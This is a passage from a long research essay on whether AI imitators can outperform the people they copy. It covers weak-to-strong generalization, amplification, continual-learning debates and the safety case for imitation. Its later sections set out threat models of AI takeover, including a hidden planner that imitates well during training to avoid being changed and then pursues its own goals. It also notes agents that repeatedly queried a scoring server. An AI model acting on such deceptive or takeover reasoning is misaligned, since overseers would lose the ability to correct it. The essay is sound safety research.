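| One capable reasoner with an excellent understanding of people, which works out what a given character would say | Possibly release abilities that no character shows |

Karvonen's result fits the last two rows better than the first, because a single change raised or lowered the network's skill in games it had never seen. But a small chess network is very different from a model of all human writing.

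One reply to the original suggestion argued that some version of it must be true for factual knowledge and programming, because a large model has learned more of Wikipedia, and more programming languages, than any person has. Anyone who denied that this combined knowledge could be drawn out would have to claim that no prompt or amount of further training could ever elicit more than one person's share, which would be a remarkable coincidence. How far the knowledge extends would then have to be measured.

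The defender of the original suggestion replied that the denial could be more modest. Perhaps no single prompt gives access to all of a model's knowledge, because some of it appears only when the text seems to come from a certain kind of person, such as an American gun-rights activist. This seems plausible, and the model could still outperform any one person across many subjects, as an imitator of specialists does. Developers would need many prompts to get the full range of its knowledge.

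### Filling in what nobody knew

A hidden pool of knowledge might also contain answers that nobody has worked out. Cunningham describes a way this could happen, which he calls interpolation. Suppose that in a certain town a holiday apartment costs 60 euros a night more with a sea view and 40 euros more with a balcony. One visitor has seen an apartment with both for 150 euros, and one with only a balcony for 90. Another has seen the apartment with both, and one with only a sea view for 110. The first visitor can work out what a view is worth and the second what a balcony is worth, but neither can work out the price of an apartment with neither feature. A model trained on both visitors' records can:

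150 − 60 − 40 = 50 euros

Neither visitor gave this answer, so voting or choosing between their answers could not have produced it. The model beats the best human answer, which is Cunningham's strictest standard. It does so only because it assumes that the two effects are additive, and because the visitors recorded prices they had seen rather than guesses.

A model might also learn more than its writers knew if it started with better prior assumptions. If a model trained on records of astronomical observations assumed that events tend to repeat in cycles, it might find a cycle that the observers had missed. Cunningham points out that the wording of a prompt would then matter. If asked where Venus will be on June 16, the model should answer as a person of the time would, mistakes included. Given the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should continue with where Venus actually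 was, since that is what an observer would have written. As with Yudkowsky's list of primes, the text that completes the second prompt depends on the world and not on anyone's opinion.

Cunningham says he knows of no clear example of either effect in a language model, and couldn't think of a question that a model answers accurately and no human can. The nearest cases he found were a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular television episode, which perhaps nobody could write without help, and translation between two languages that no one person speaks, which he hadn't seen anyone confirm. He also infers that GPT-3 could answer questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could, because it handled Catalan fairly well although only about 0.02% of its training text was in Catalan. The inference is doubtful, since Catalan's millions of speakers also learn from texts in other languages.

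Tests graded against human answers would hide a network's ability to outdo people, so Cunningham suggests a different test for image recognition. Researchers could photograph real dogs, so that they know the right answer without asking anyone, or blur existing photographs until people can no longer recognize what is in them. A network trained only on human labels might recognize signs of a dog that people miss.

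### Students that outperform weaker teachers

Researchers have measured the effect of a learner's prior knowledge most directly by having one AI system imitate a weaker one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, used this setup as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The study used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest.

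The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, then had it answer new questions.
2. They trained a larger model on the small model's answers, mistakes included.
3. For comparison, they trained the same larger model on correct answers.

They reported the share of the gap between teacher and student that the weak answers recovered:

share recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct answers − teacher's accuracy)

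Suppose a teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on the teacher's answers is right 70% of the time, and the same student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time. Training on the teacher's answers then closes 50% of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the student reaches with correct answers. An exact imitator of the teacher would close 0% of the gap, because it would also be right 60% of the time.

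| Task | Share recovered with plain training | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Share rises | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Share falls | Training models of intermediate size in turn |
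| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Share stays low | Further training on the text without labels |

The student models beat their teachers in almost every setting, though their only training on the task came from the teachers' answers. Burns and colleagues explain that the students already had most of the relevant ability from pretraining, and that the teachers' answers mainly showed them which task to do. This ability was not hard to bring out in the largest models, since five worked examples in the prompt did about as well as further training on many of the language tasks.

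The students still copied some of their teachers' errors. A student that always answered correctly would agree with its teacher only as often as the teacher was right, but the students often agreed with their teachers noticeably more than that. When a student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the examples once. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points, but choosing that moment required the correct answers.

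Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a loss term that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where the teacher disagreed. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or hurt performance, when the student and teacher were close in size.

Burns and colleagues point out that the larger student models had learned from text by people who could already do these tasks well. The experiment therefore shows that an imitator can greatly exceed its immediate teacher, but not that it can exceed people. They also warn that future models may predict human behavior so well that they easily copy human errors. The students in this experiment may have avoided some errors only because another model's mistakes were hard to learn.

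### Why too much imitation removes the gain

The students keep their advantage only if something stops them from becoming exact imitators as they see more examples, and several theoretical papers try to identify what that is.

One argument uses squared errors. Suppose the student can represent the truth but not all of the teacher's mistakes, that any average of two functions it can represent is also one it can represent, and that training finds the one closest to the teacher. The student's error then satisfies

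student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

Each term is a mean squared difference over all questions. If the teacher's error is 25 and the disagreement is 9, the student's error is at most 16. If the student matches the teacher exactly, the disagreement is 0 and their errors are equal. The linear formulas that copied Goldberg's psychologists gained accuracy in much the same way. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the result to losses that compare probability distributions and recommends against training the student for too long.

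A student model can outperform its teacher even when it has no built-in advantage. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyzed two linear models of the same kind, the first trained on noisy data and the second only on the first one's answers. When the student has fewer examples than weights to learn, it can't reproduce the teacher completely, and what it leaves out may be mostly noise. With too few examples it also misses the real pattern, but under some conditions the student beats its teacher in a middle range. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, who found that beyond a certain point, additional teacher answers shrank the student's advantage toward zero.

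*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a simple image network trained on labels from an even simpler teacher. With plenty of data, the student corrected the teacher's wrong labels early in training, and more training could then make it worse, as Burns and colleagues had observed. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in one idealized kind of network the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. Under other conditions, it finds no improvement.

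### Retests in 2026

Later experiments suggest that the original results depend heavily on the test. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that models trained on a weaker model's judgments of which answer people prefer can look successful on similar data but fail on other sets of preferences. This training can apparently pull a model away from general knowledge it already had. Limiting how far the model's internal state could move from its original form improved results on new data.

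Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested a small and a medium-sized open model on a similar task in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days. That figure may be too high, because the agents could check their answers against a scoring server as often as they liked, and some tried many random starting points and kept the best. The method that reached 97% also worked on mathematics and programming tests, but another method failed on programming.

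One of the agents' methods shows how a student's prior knowledge can overrule its teacher. It estimates how reliable the teacher is and combines the teacher's answer with the student's own opinion. Suppose the student gives answer A a probability of 80%, and the teacher, which is right 70% of the time, says B. The combined probability of A is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

The student therefore trains mainly toward A. If its own probability for A were only 55%, the same calculation would give 34%, and the student would train mainly toward the teacher's answer. When Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the gain was half a point, within the margin of error. They found that the base model's own preferences were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that a better way of eliciting them would have helped.

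## Running imitators faster, in many copies, and in steps

The mechanisms described so far all improve single answers. Imitators can also outdo the people they copy without giving better answers, because a developer can run them faster than a person works and in many copies at once. The proof that an exact imitator only matches its demonstrators compares one attempt by each and ignores how long the attempts take.

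Suppose an engineer needs 40 hours to design a part, and an exact imitator of her works ten times as fast. In four hours, she can produce only a rough sketch, while the imitator can finish the design. But the extra speed doesn't help with a problem she could never solve.

Running extra copies of a model, like giving one model extra tries, helps if someone can recognize a good answer. Copies can also divide the work, which helps only if the problem has parts they can do separately.

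In Wen and colleagues' study, nine AI agents far outperformed two researchers, which suggests how much more time and more copies might help. But the agents had a scoring server and ran on a frontier model that had also learned from rewards, so the result doesn't show what a group of pure imitators would have achieved.

### Amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed using a person with a group of imitators as the next demonstrator. *Amplification* is his name for the step that turns the person into this stronger team. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the version closest to plain imitation as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model. Each round has three steps:

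1. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current imitator. She splits each question into smaller ones, gives those to the copies and combines their answers.
2. A new imitator learns to give her final answers directly.
3. The person gets copies of the new imitator as assistants, and the next round begins.

In the second step, an exact imitator of the person and her assistants can only match them. But the person and her assistants together are better than the person alone, and they improve with each round. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano argues that imitation need not stop at the human level because demonstrators can use AI systems themselves.

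Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the loop on five small computing tasks. One amounts to tracking a parcel among eight people, each of whom always passes it to the same person: 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 1, 4 to 6, 6 to 8 and 8 to 4. The task is to say who holds the parcel after a given number of passes. The person answering can look up one pass at a time and ask her assistants two questions.

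In the first round, the assistants can't yet answer any questions, but the demonstrator can work out two or three passes using lookups alone. For example, she finds that a parcel starting with person 1 is with person 5 after two passes. The imitator then learns to answer questions about two or three passes.

In the second round, the person has to work out where the same parcel is after four passes. She asks one assistant who has it after two passes and gets 5. She then asks another who has a parcel two passes after person 5 had it and gets 7, the correct answer. For five passes, she looks up one more and gets 1. With the same few steps she can answer any question up to seven passes, and the imitator learns those answers too. The third round reaches 15 passes, the fourth 31 and the fifth 63. The final imitator answers questions in one step that would take the person up to 63 lookups without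 help.

Because a person's time is expensive, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how a person splits questions and combines answers, and that model then produces most of the training data. In the experiments, the loop needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of splitting per task, while a network trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of them. The loop learned almost as quickly as that network but used about twice as much computation per question.

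In the experiments, a hand-written program split up the tasks without any human involvement, and a computer could check every answer. According to OpenAI's *Amplifying AI training*, working with a human would have introduced complications, and tasks beyond human ability were too hard for a prototype. The experiments show that the loop can learn without anyone supplying the final answers, but not that people can split up real problems.

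Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person comparing two designs for a city's transit system. She could have copies of the imitator estimate costs, forecast ridership and look for risks, then weigh the results herself. They argue that this division of work need not be efficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one alone, the next imitator can still learn from their joint answers.

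### Where errors grow

Each round builds on the previous round's answers, so mistakes can accumulate. Suppose a new imitator fails to reproduce the team's answer 1% of the time, and one wrong answer from an assistant always makes the team's answer wrong. After the first round, every question depends on two assistants' answers, so the team is right only when both assistants are right.

| Number of passes | Person with assistants | New imitator |
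|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 100% | 99.0% |
| 4–7 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| 8–15 | 94.1% | 93.2% |
| 16–31 | 86.9% | 86.0% |
| 32–63 | 74.0% | 73.2% |

The imitator's error rate roughly doubles with each round. Cutting the copying error to 0.1% would raise the last figure to about 97%, so running many rounds requires very accurate imitation.

Christiano and colleagues saw a milder version of the same pattern. The imitator was always less accurate than the team it copied, and the team was slightly less accurate at each new length than the imitator was at the previous one. More training reduced the errors at shorter lengths, so fewer carried over to longer ones.

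The calculation leaves out errors in splitting the question. The person may ask the wrong smaller questions, or the model that imitates her may mispredict what she would ask. The assistants also need training on every kind of smaller question that comes up. Random mistakes in the training answers may partly cancel out, as the wrong digit labels did, but a consistent mistake in one round carries over to the next.

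In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano compares the loop with the training of AlphaGo Zero, whose network, like AlphaZero's, learned to predict the choices of its own search. The rules of Go determine the winner, and training on those results can correct a mistaken judgment. Amplification has no outside score, and the standard for a good answer depends entirely on how the person combines the smaller ones, so the loop would not expose an error that she and her assistants share. A commenter on Christiano's post called making the learning step safe the hardest challenge of the approach.

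### When the machine can't copy the method

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano discusses a simpler design, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. He thinks some obvious objections are weaker than they look. For example, if the user isn't good at the task, the copycat can imitate the user working with another AI system. His main worry is that machines and people have different abilities, so a machine that is better than people at many things may still be unable to do a task the way they do it.

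His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks over the pile the other 5%. The robot takes ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does. By many natural measures, the best copy of the person is a robot that knocks the blocks over every time, because that is the only part of the person's behavior it can match.

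The standard training loss gives the same result. Suppose the robot can manage the three-second stack at most once in a thousand tries. If it knocks the pile over the rest of the time, its average loss is

−0.95 × ln 0.001 − 0.05 × ln 0.999 = 6.56

If the robot knocks the pile over 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly, the loss is 6.71. Slow stacking never appears in the record, so any probability the robot gives it is wasted, even though the person wants slow stacking. A critic replied that a good enough predictor would learn everything the person does that it is capable of learning, and that the example describes a poor approximation to one. The critic is right about an exact imitator, but the robot can't become one.

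The grandmaster models described earlier faced a similar mismatch, because their demonstrators calculated before choosing moves and the networks had to answer in a single pass. Yudkowsky has made the same point about Go, and Christiano agreed. Yudkowsky thinks it would be harder to build a program whose games a scholar couldn't tell from those of Shusaku, a great 19th-century player, than to build one that beats Shusaku.

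One solution is to reward the robot for how well it achieves what the person intended, but that is outcome-based training. Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* explores another, a game with three players. Hugh, a person, always does the task but tries to look like the machine. Arthur, the machine, tries to look like Hugh. Eva, a second AI system, tries to tell them apart. In the blocks example, Eva would notice that only Hugh finishes in three seconds, so Hugh would slow down to ten, and Arthur could then copy him. Arthur is rewarded only for passing as Hugh, and Hugh makes all the judgments about how to achieve a good result.

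*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* uses a video game to show why Hugh has to adapt. Suppose Hugh sometimes collects a star while playing, which the machine can't learn to do. Eva then treats collecting stars as the sign of a human, and the machine may keep trying to collect them and score very few points, even if it could have matched Hugh's score in another way. Hugh has to notice this and stop collecting stars.

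The game can teach Arthur only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of the two players' abilities: tasks that both can do in ways Eva can't tell apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way of moving. The method could therefore leave the machine below both the person's level and its own potential. To get past this limit, Christiano proposes repeating the process with AI assistants, much as in amplification, but he is less certain how often that would work.

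### What a group understands

In 2018, Yudkowsky published a critique of amplification, to which Christiano added replies. Yudkowsky started from the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but answers messages in it by following written rules. The person and the rules together can produce fluent Chinese that the person doesn't understand. Yudkowsky argued that a large group of imitators could likewise understand something that none of its members does. The members' good intentions help only with what they themselves understand, so the group's behavior need not reflect those intentions.

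Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that depends on calculus. Suppose each member of the group works for one day, starts out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. Yudkowsky didn't see how such a group could invent the method unless its members blindly carried out the steps of a larger program that understood it. Their decency would then have no effect on the outcome, because each of them would only be carrying out a small step.

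Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on good parts adding up to a good whole. In his view, a system goes wrong when something in it is optimizing for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that make them more capable without introducing such optimization, and then repeat. He accepted that the plan fails if the group's combined work itself optimizes for the wrong thing. He thought the remaining disagreement was whether difficult thinking can be broken into small pieces, and he proposed settling it by testing concrete tasks on which the two expected different results.

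Yudkowsky also argued that amplification can bring out only what the starting agent would eventually reach on its own. For example, a Go network's moves might get somewhat better the longer it runs, up to a point. Training a second network to jump straight to the result of a long run saves time, but without an outside measure of success, the process can't get beyond the point where the first network stops improving. Christiano agreed that amplification works no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people to converge on good enough answers eventually, even if each has little time. On this view, imitation is still limited to what a person could work out with unlimited time, and nobody knows how much that is.

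The parcel task is a small example of Yudkowsky's premise. The program that splits the questions never sees the full list of passes, yet the final imitator can track a parcel through all of them. This is harmless because each split provably gives the right answer if the smaller answers are right. Comparing transit systems or inventing a training method has no such guarantee, so success on the parcel task is weak evidence about the cases that worry Yudkowsky.

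Christiano later argued that progress in language models had weakened Yudkowsky's case, because the models do useful work and broadly agree with people about what one ought to do, even though they imitate people inexactly. He expected the same of large groups of models, though he called that unclear. A researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's views replied that he still doubted the insight needed for hard mathematics could be divided among many weak reasoners, and that there was little evidence either way.

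### Imitating months of learning

The members of Yudkowsky's imagined group each work for only a day because months of recorded work per person would be too expensive to collect. In a 2025 exchange on LessWrong, the AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes and Cole Wyeth disagreed about whether an imitator could copy months of human work at all. Wyeth had proposed building on imitators of people. Byrnes objected that a person keeps learning while working on a problem, but an imitator captures only what the person could do when the recording was made.

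Byrnes illustrated this with AlphaZero. Suppose its developers stop training when it reaches a rating of 2500. They then give a second network a complete record of how AlphaZero improved from 0 to 2500, and ask it to continue improving to 3500 without self-play or changes to its parameters. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2500 should score about 0.3 points in 100 games against one rated 3500. Byrnes was sure the second network would fail. He sees the step from 2500 to 3500 as the same kind of process as a person's move from confusion to expertise over weeks or months.

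Wyeth at first agreed that the chess claim was false. When Byrnes clarified that he also meant future imitators, Wyeth said it would be true of them, as long as the imitator could use the same chess simulator as AlphaZero and play about as many games. He thought a good enough imitator would copy how people learn along with everything else they do. He imagined a network trained only by imitation that updates itself as it works, in a way it learned from watching people learn.

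A third participant suggested that a language model could write out AlphaZero's method as text, listing positions, looking ahead, revising its estimates and then training on the revised ones. Byrnes had no particular objection, but said this missed his point because the method would work by changing the model's parameters. If the changes came from a goal other than imitation, such as winning games, the model would no longer be a pure imitator. He gave the example of a Pac-Man program that learns from players who are kind to the ghosts. If it then trains for a high score, it will soon stop being kind to them.

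Byrnes also asked why Wyeth needed anything more elaborate if people's learning can be imitated. Developers could imitate one capable person and run a million copies at 100 times human speed to get 100 million years of work in one year. Wyeth replied that it may be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years. No human has lived that long, so no record could show what a faithful imitation would do. He also wanted a plan that would eventually go well beyond the human level.

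Byrnes developed his side in 2026 in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. In the discussion that followed, he proposed training a language model on text with everything about linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. Nobody has run the experiment, but he predicts that the model would fail at hard questions that go beyond the books, because the ideas build on one another and the model has only a fixed number of layers to work through them. Nobody can understand eigenvectors, for example, without first understanding matrix multiplication. The model's parameters don't change as it reads, so it has to start again from the raw text for every new word.

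One commenter replied that the model could write explanations for itself, which would let later steps start further ahead. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook material. Another commenter argued that the limit comes from the transformer design and would apply under any training method, so a design that carried more information from one step to the next might avoid it. If so, Byrnes's argument counts against today's imitators, but Wyeth's claim about future ones could still be true.

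Some evidence also suggests that developers can do without the kind of learning Byrnes has in mind. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that notes and memory files will make language models quite useful at tasks that need new knowledge during 2026 and 2027, although some models still bring up their notes when they aren't relevant.

Researchers have trained networks to imitate the record of another program as it learned a task by trial and error, and some of these networks then improved on the task without changing their parameters. Byrnes pointed out that they may have learned only the teacher's final strategy. A person who watches a friend take an hour to beat a video-game boss may then beat it in five minutes, without having learned anything about how to learn. He suggested cutting off the record well before the teacher reaches its best play and seeing whether the imitator goes on to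 surpass everything it saw, which would directly test a small version of the AlphaZero case. A commenter thought one published graph showed this, but later agreed that he had misread it.

Byrnes also doubts that language models can come up with useful new concepts and train them into themselves without outside help. This matters for amplification, which retrains its imitators on their own joint answers. Another commenter cited a new system in which a language model writes mathematical proofs and a program called Lean checks them. Byrnes replied that Lean identifies the valid proofs for the system, whereas people made progress in mathematics long before such programs existed.

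## Whether the safety case for imitation survives the extra skill

The safety case for imitation is that a system that copies people shouldn't do what no person would do. An imitator that outplays all its demonstrators at chess, or does a month of their work in a day, already differs from them in some way. Whether it is still safe depends on which difference gave it the skill.

### What no human has done

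Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, imagine an imitator that gains total control over humanity and then causes or allows human extinction. No human has ever had such control, and very few people would accept extinction if they had it. The system would therefore be a very bad imitation and easy to tell apart from a person, whereas an advanced imitator should copy people well. They contrast this with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which are trained for competence rather than human likeness. They want regulators to restrict such agents without putting the same burden on imitators.

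Grilo (2024) shared a draft of the paper in a forum post also titled *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Matthew Barnett objected that people have never taken control of humanity because they lacked the ability, which doesn't show that none of them would if they could. There is no record of what a person does after suddenly gaining that much power. Barnett agreed that imitation is probably safe, but only because he doubts that it will produce very powerful systems, so any mechanism that raises the limit on an imitator's skill weakens his reason for confidence.

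Grilo answered that most people lose interest in more wealth and power well before they could threaten everyone else, and that a good imitator would share this trait. He thought very few people would want 10 trillion dollars without broad consent, while Barnett would be surprised if fewer than 10% did. They agreed that the vast majority would not want human extinction. This part of the safety case concerns what people want, so it could also hold for an imitator more capable than they are. But it relies on extrapolation, as Barnett pointed out, because nobody has been in that position.

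Geoffrey Miller raised a different objection, that some extremists do want most or all people dead. *Conditioning Predictive Models* credits imitation with many of the safety benefits of predicting people, but its reason is that both methods try to produce what *safe* humans would. Grilo replied that extremist groups won't train the most powerful models, which addresses only the case of a model trained solely on extremists. A model of everyone also includes extremists, and it infers from the context whom to copy, as the chess model did when it estimated its players' skill. If one recorded person in 100,000 were dangerous in this way, a million exact copies of recorded people, drawn at random, would include about ten dangerous ones.

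### Whether copying a planner produces a planner

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an imitator could become dangerous. Some of their answers hold no matter how skilled the imitator is, and others rely on human limits.

In a short story by Gwern Branwen, a text predictor comes to believe that it is the AI in a tale about an AI takeover and plays the part. Cohen and Hutter reply that the human author of such a tale couldn't write a plan that works in the real world, so an imitator of that author would produce only a rough outline. This assumes that an imitator can't exceed the skill of the person it imitates. A model that has pooled many people's knowledge might fill in steps that no single author could, although it would then be writing better than the author it is supposed to predict.

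Yudkowsky has argued that a system able to imitate people's planning must contain the ability to plan, and that gaining control over people would be useful to this planning part. Cohen and Hutter reply that human planning is decent but a bit lazy, and that predicting people doesn't require anything more thorough. That reply also depends on people's limits, but their other one doesn't. It is that a planning routine takes in a goal and a list of possible actions and returns a plan, but the plan isn't carried out unless something connects the routine to the world. An imitator that works out how a person would order computer parts by email hasn't sent any emails. But developers do connect imitators to email accounts. The imitator then carries out its prediction of what a person would do, so the safety case again depends on how good the prediction is.

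Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worried about small errors in predicting human decisions. A flexible model trained on those decisions should learn something like the process that produces them, including planning, but it won't learn that process exactly. A person may plan only a limited time ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the imitator might learn the planning without the limit. Krueger was unsure how much this matters, because mistakes in copying might be harmless and developers could choose models that are unlikely to learn planning.

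Cohen and Hutter answer that no human acts like a planner that would take over the world just to be sure of success. Even people who agonize for hours over the wording of a paper are easy to distinguish from such a planner. A model that acted like a person in most situations and like a perfect planner in a few would be a needlessly complicated explanation of the data, and training would correct it if a better explanation were nearby. Krueger has responded that he has neural networks in mind, not ideal predictors. A network often seems to learn a general rule first and the exceptions later, so it might learn to plan before it learns to plan with human limits.

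The chess results mostly support Cohen and Hutter here. Maia lost its demonstrators' scattered mistakes but kept many of the regular ones. People's limited foresight and effort affect nearly everything they do, so these limits are the kind of regular feature a network keeps. The models of grandmasters were also far worse at planning than the grandmasters themselves, who calculate before they move. But averaging out mistakes works only because the imitator leaves out part of what people do, and nobody decides which part. If people showed restraint as irregularly as they make mistakes, a network could lose that restraint in the same way.

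Christiano distinguishes a system that plans because it is copying people who plan from one that pursues its own aim and imitates well as a means to it. Krueger's worry would become serious in the second case, because the system might stop imitating once that no longer served its aim. Christiano thought the language models of the time were clearly closer to the first case. It was much easier to get them to solve a hard problem by having them imitate a person solving it than by giving them a text that they could predict only by solving it, like Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors.

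A participant in the same discussion expected a shift to the second case once models become good enough to infer facts about people from knowledge of the wider world, such as how evolution shaped the brain. That would make unwritten knowledge the most worrying source of extra skill. Others doubted that training would favor such a predictor, partly because searching for the best prediction each time takes a lot of computation. Christiano added that a fast imitator, or an imitator of people with AI assistants, is superhuman without containing such a predictor.

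Cohen and Hutter consider a related possibility, a hidden planner that imitates well during training so that training won't change it, then acts on its own goals later. They argue that such a planner would do nothing during training except approve the output of the part of the network that imitates, so training would tend to replace it with something that always approves, or repurpose it for something more useful. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and depends on the network's design. The argument is also weaker if the planner's reasoning makes the predictions accurate, as in Christiano's second case, because training would then preserve that reasoning. Cohen and Hutter would still expect the planner to gradually stop deciding whether to imitate, since training makes no use of that decision.

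### One limit on skill and on disasters

The bound behind the ceiling on imitation also provides a guarantee of safety. It applies to any result scored from 0 to 1, so it applies to a disaster that counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the total variation distance between the imitator's runs and its demonstrators' runs is D, then

imitator's average score ≤ demonstrators' average score + D

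imitator's chance of a disaster ≤ demonstrators' chance of a disaster + D

The table shows what each distance allows, starting from an expected score of 0.50 against one of the original players.

| Distance D | Largest gain in rating | Largest rise in the chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0007 points | one in a million |
| 0.001 | 0.7 points | one in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 7 points | one in 100 |
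| 0.1 | 70 points | one in 10 |
| 0.43 | 450 points | 43 in 100 |

ChessFormer 1000 is rated about 450 points above the best player in its training data, which raises its expected score against that player from 0.50 to about 0.93. The distance between the model's games and the player's must therefore be at least 0.43. At that distance, the bound allows something the player never does to happen in 43% of the model's games. For the same bound to guarantee that the chance of a disaster rises by no more than one in a million, the imitator would have to gain less than a thousandth of a rating point.

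This doesn't make a skilled imitator dangerous. One imitator could be 0.43 away from its demonstrators because it has stopped leaving its queen where the opponent can take it, and another because it does something bizarre in 43% of its games. ChessFormer 1000 is clearly harmless, but we know that from looking at its moves, not from the guarantee.

In earlier work, Cohen and Hutter had to choose between skill and closeness to a human mentor. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), they propose an agent that learns from rewards but acts cautiously and asks the mentor for help less and less. They remark that an imitator should mostly act only as the mentor would, and that the main value of their agent is that it might do significantly better than some mentors. They could prove this only for a toy case and argued informally for the rest.

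### Forty common moves in a row

Low-temperature sampling, which produced most of the measured gains in chess, moves an imitator a long way by this measure. Suppose the likeliest move in every position has a probability of 0.5 among the demonstrators, and the imitator always plays it. The chance that a demonstrator would play the same 40 moves against the same replies is

0.5^40 ≈ 0.0000000000009

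or about one in a trillion. Even if the likeliest move had a probability of 0.9 every time, the chance would be only about 1.5%. The distance between the greedy imitator and its demonstrators is therefore close to 1, the maximum, and the bound guarantees nothing.

Yet each of the 40 moves was the one that people play most often. Under these assumptions, no other 40-move game is more likely, even though this one has a probability of only one in a trillion. The game is strange because it is so consistent, whereas a demonstrator would choose the most common move about 20 times out of 40, and almost never more than 30 times. Anyone who knew the demonstrators' habits could recognize the greedy imitator after a dozen moves, so it isn't the faithful copy that Cohen and Hutter's argument assumes.

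An imitator sampled at a low temperature could still be safer than a faithful copy of its demonstrators. Lowering the temperature makes unusual acts rarer, so it should reduce harms that require an act few people would commit. If people do something reckless 1% of the time and something sensible the other 99%, the chance of at least one reckless act in 40 decisions is 33%. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of a reckless act falls to about 0.01% per decision and about 0.4% over 40 decisions. Greedy sampling would never choose the reckless act.

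The same setting removes good behavior that is uncommon at any one step. If a long project will end badly unless someone stops to ask a colleague about it, and a person does so 10% of the time at each of 40 steps, only 0.9^40, or 1.5%, of human attempts would reach the end with no one asking. The greedy imitator never asks, because carrying on is always the most common choice, so it reaches the bad end every time, even though nine people in ten would make the same choice at each step.

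Sampling at low temperature makes harmful actions less likely if only a minority of people take them, but more likely if most people do, just as it reduces scattered mistakes in chess but makes common traps worse. People seldom cause catastrophes by doing the usual thing at every step, though some industrial accidents seem to happen much like that.

A defender of imitation can add that the imitator takes into account what has happened so far. If 30 ordinary steps had led to the edge of a disaster, most people who noticed would stop, and a greedy imitator would do the same. This is a good answer when the record contains people in similar situations. But an imitator that has taken the most common choice 30 times in a row may be in a situation that none of its demonstrators ever reached, where it has to extrapolate from what they did elsewhere.

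### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed the quantilizer, a way to improve on imitation while limiting how much more likely any act can become. *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes it as something between copying people and optimizing a score. To illustrate the problem it addresses, MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market that ignores whether it causes a crash, because its instructions didn't mention one.

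A quantilizer starts with the acts that people take, ranks them by the score, keeps the best-scoring share q of them, and picks from that share at random. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%. With q = 1 it is an exact imitator, and as q approaches 0 it takes the best-scoring act that any demonstrator would ever take. Whatever the score rewards, for every act

quantilizer's probability ≤ demonstrators' probability / q

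If people cause a crash once in a million tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes one at most once in 100,000 tries. The same tenfold limit applies to harms that the score leaves out. If people cause an average of 5 dollars of such harm per act, the quantilizer causes an average of at most 50 dollars.

Carey shows that the guarantee on harm requires a limit on how good the unscored part of the outcome can be. Otherwise people's average could look fine because enormous hidden benefits balance enormous hidden harms, and the top 10% by score might contain only the harms. Without that limit, plain imitation is the only strategy with a guarantee.

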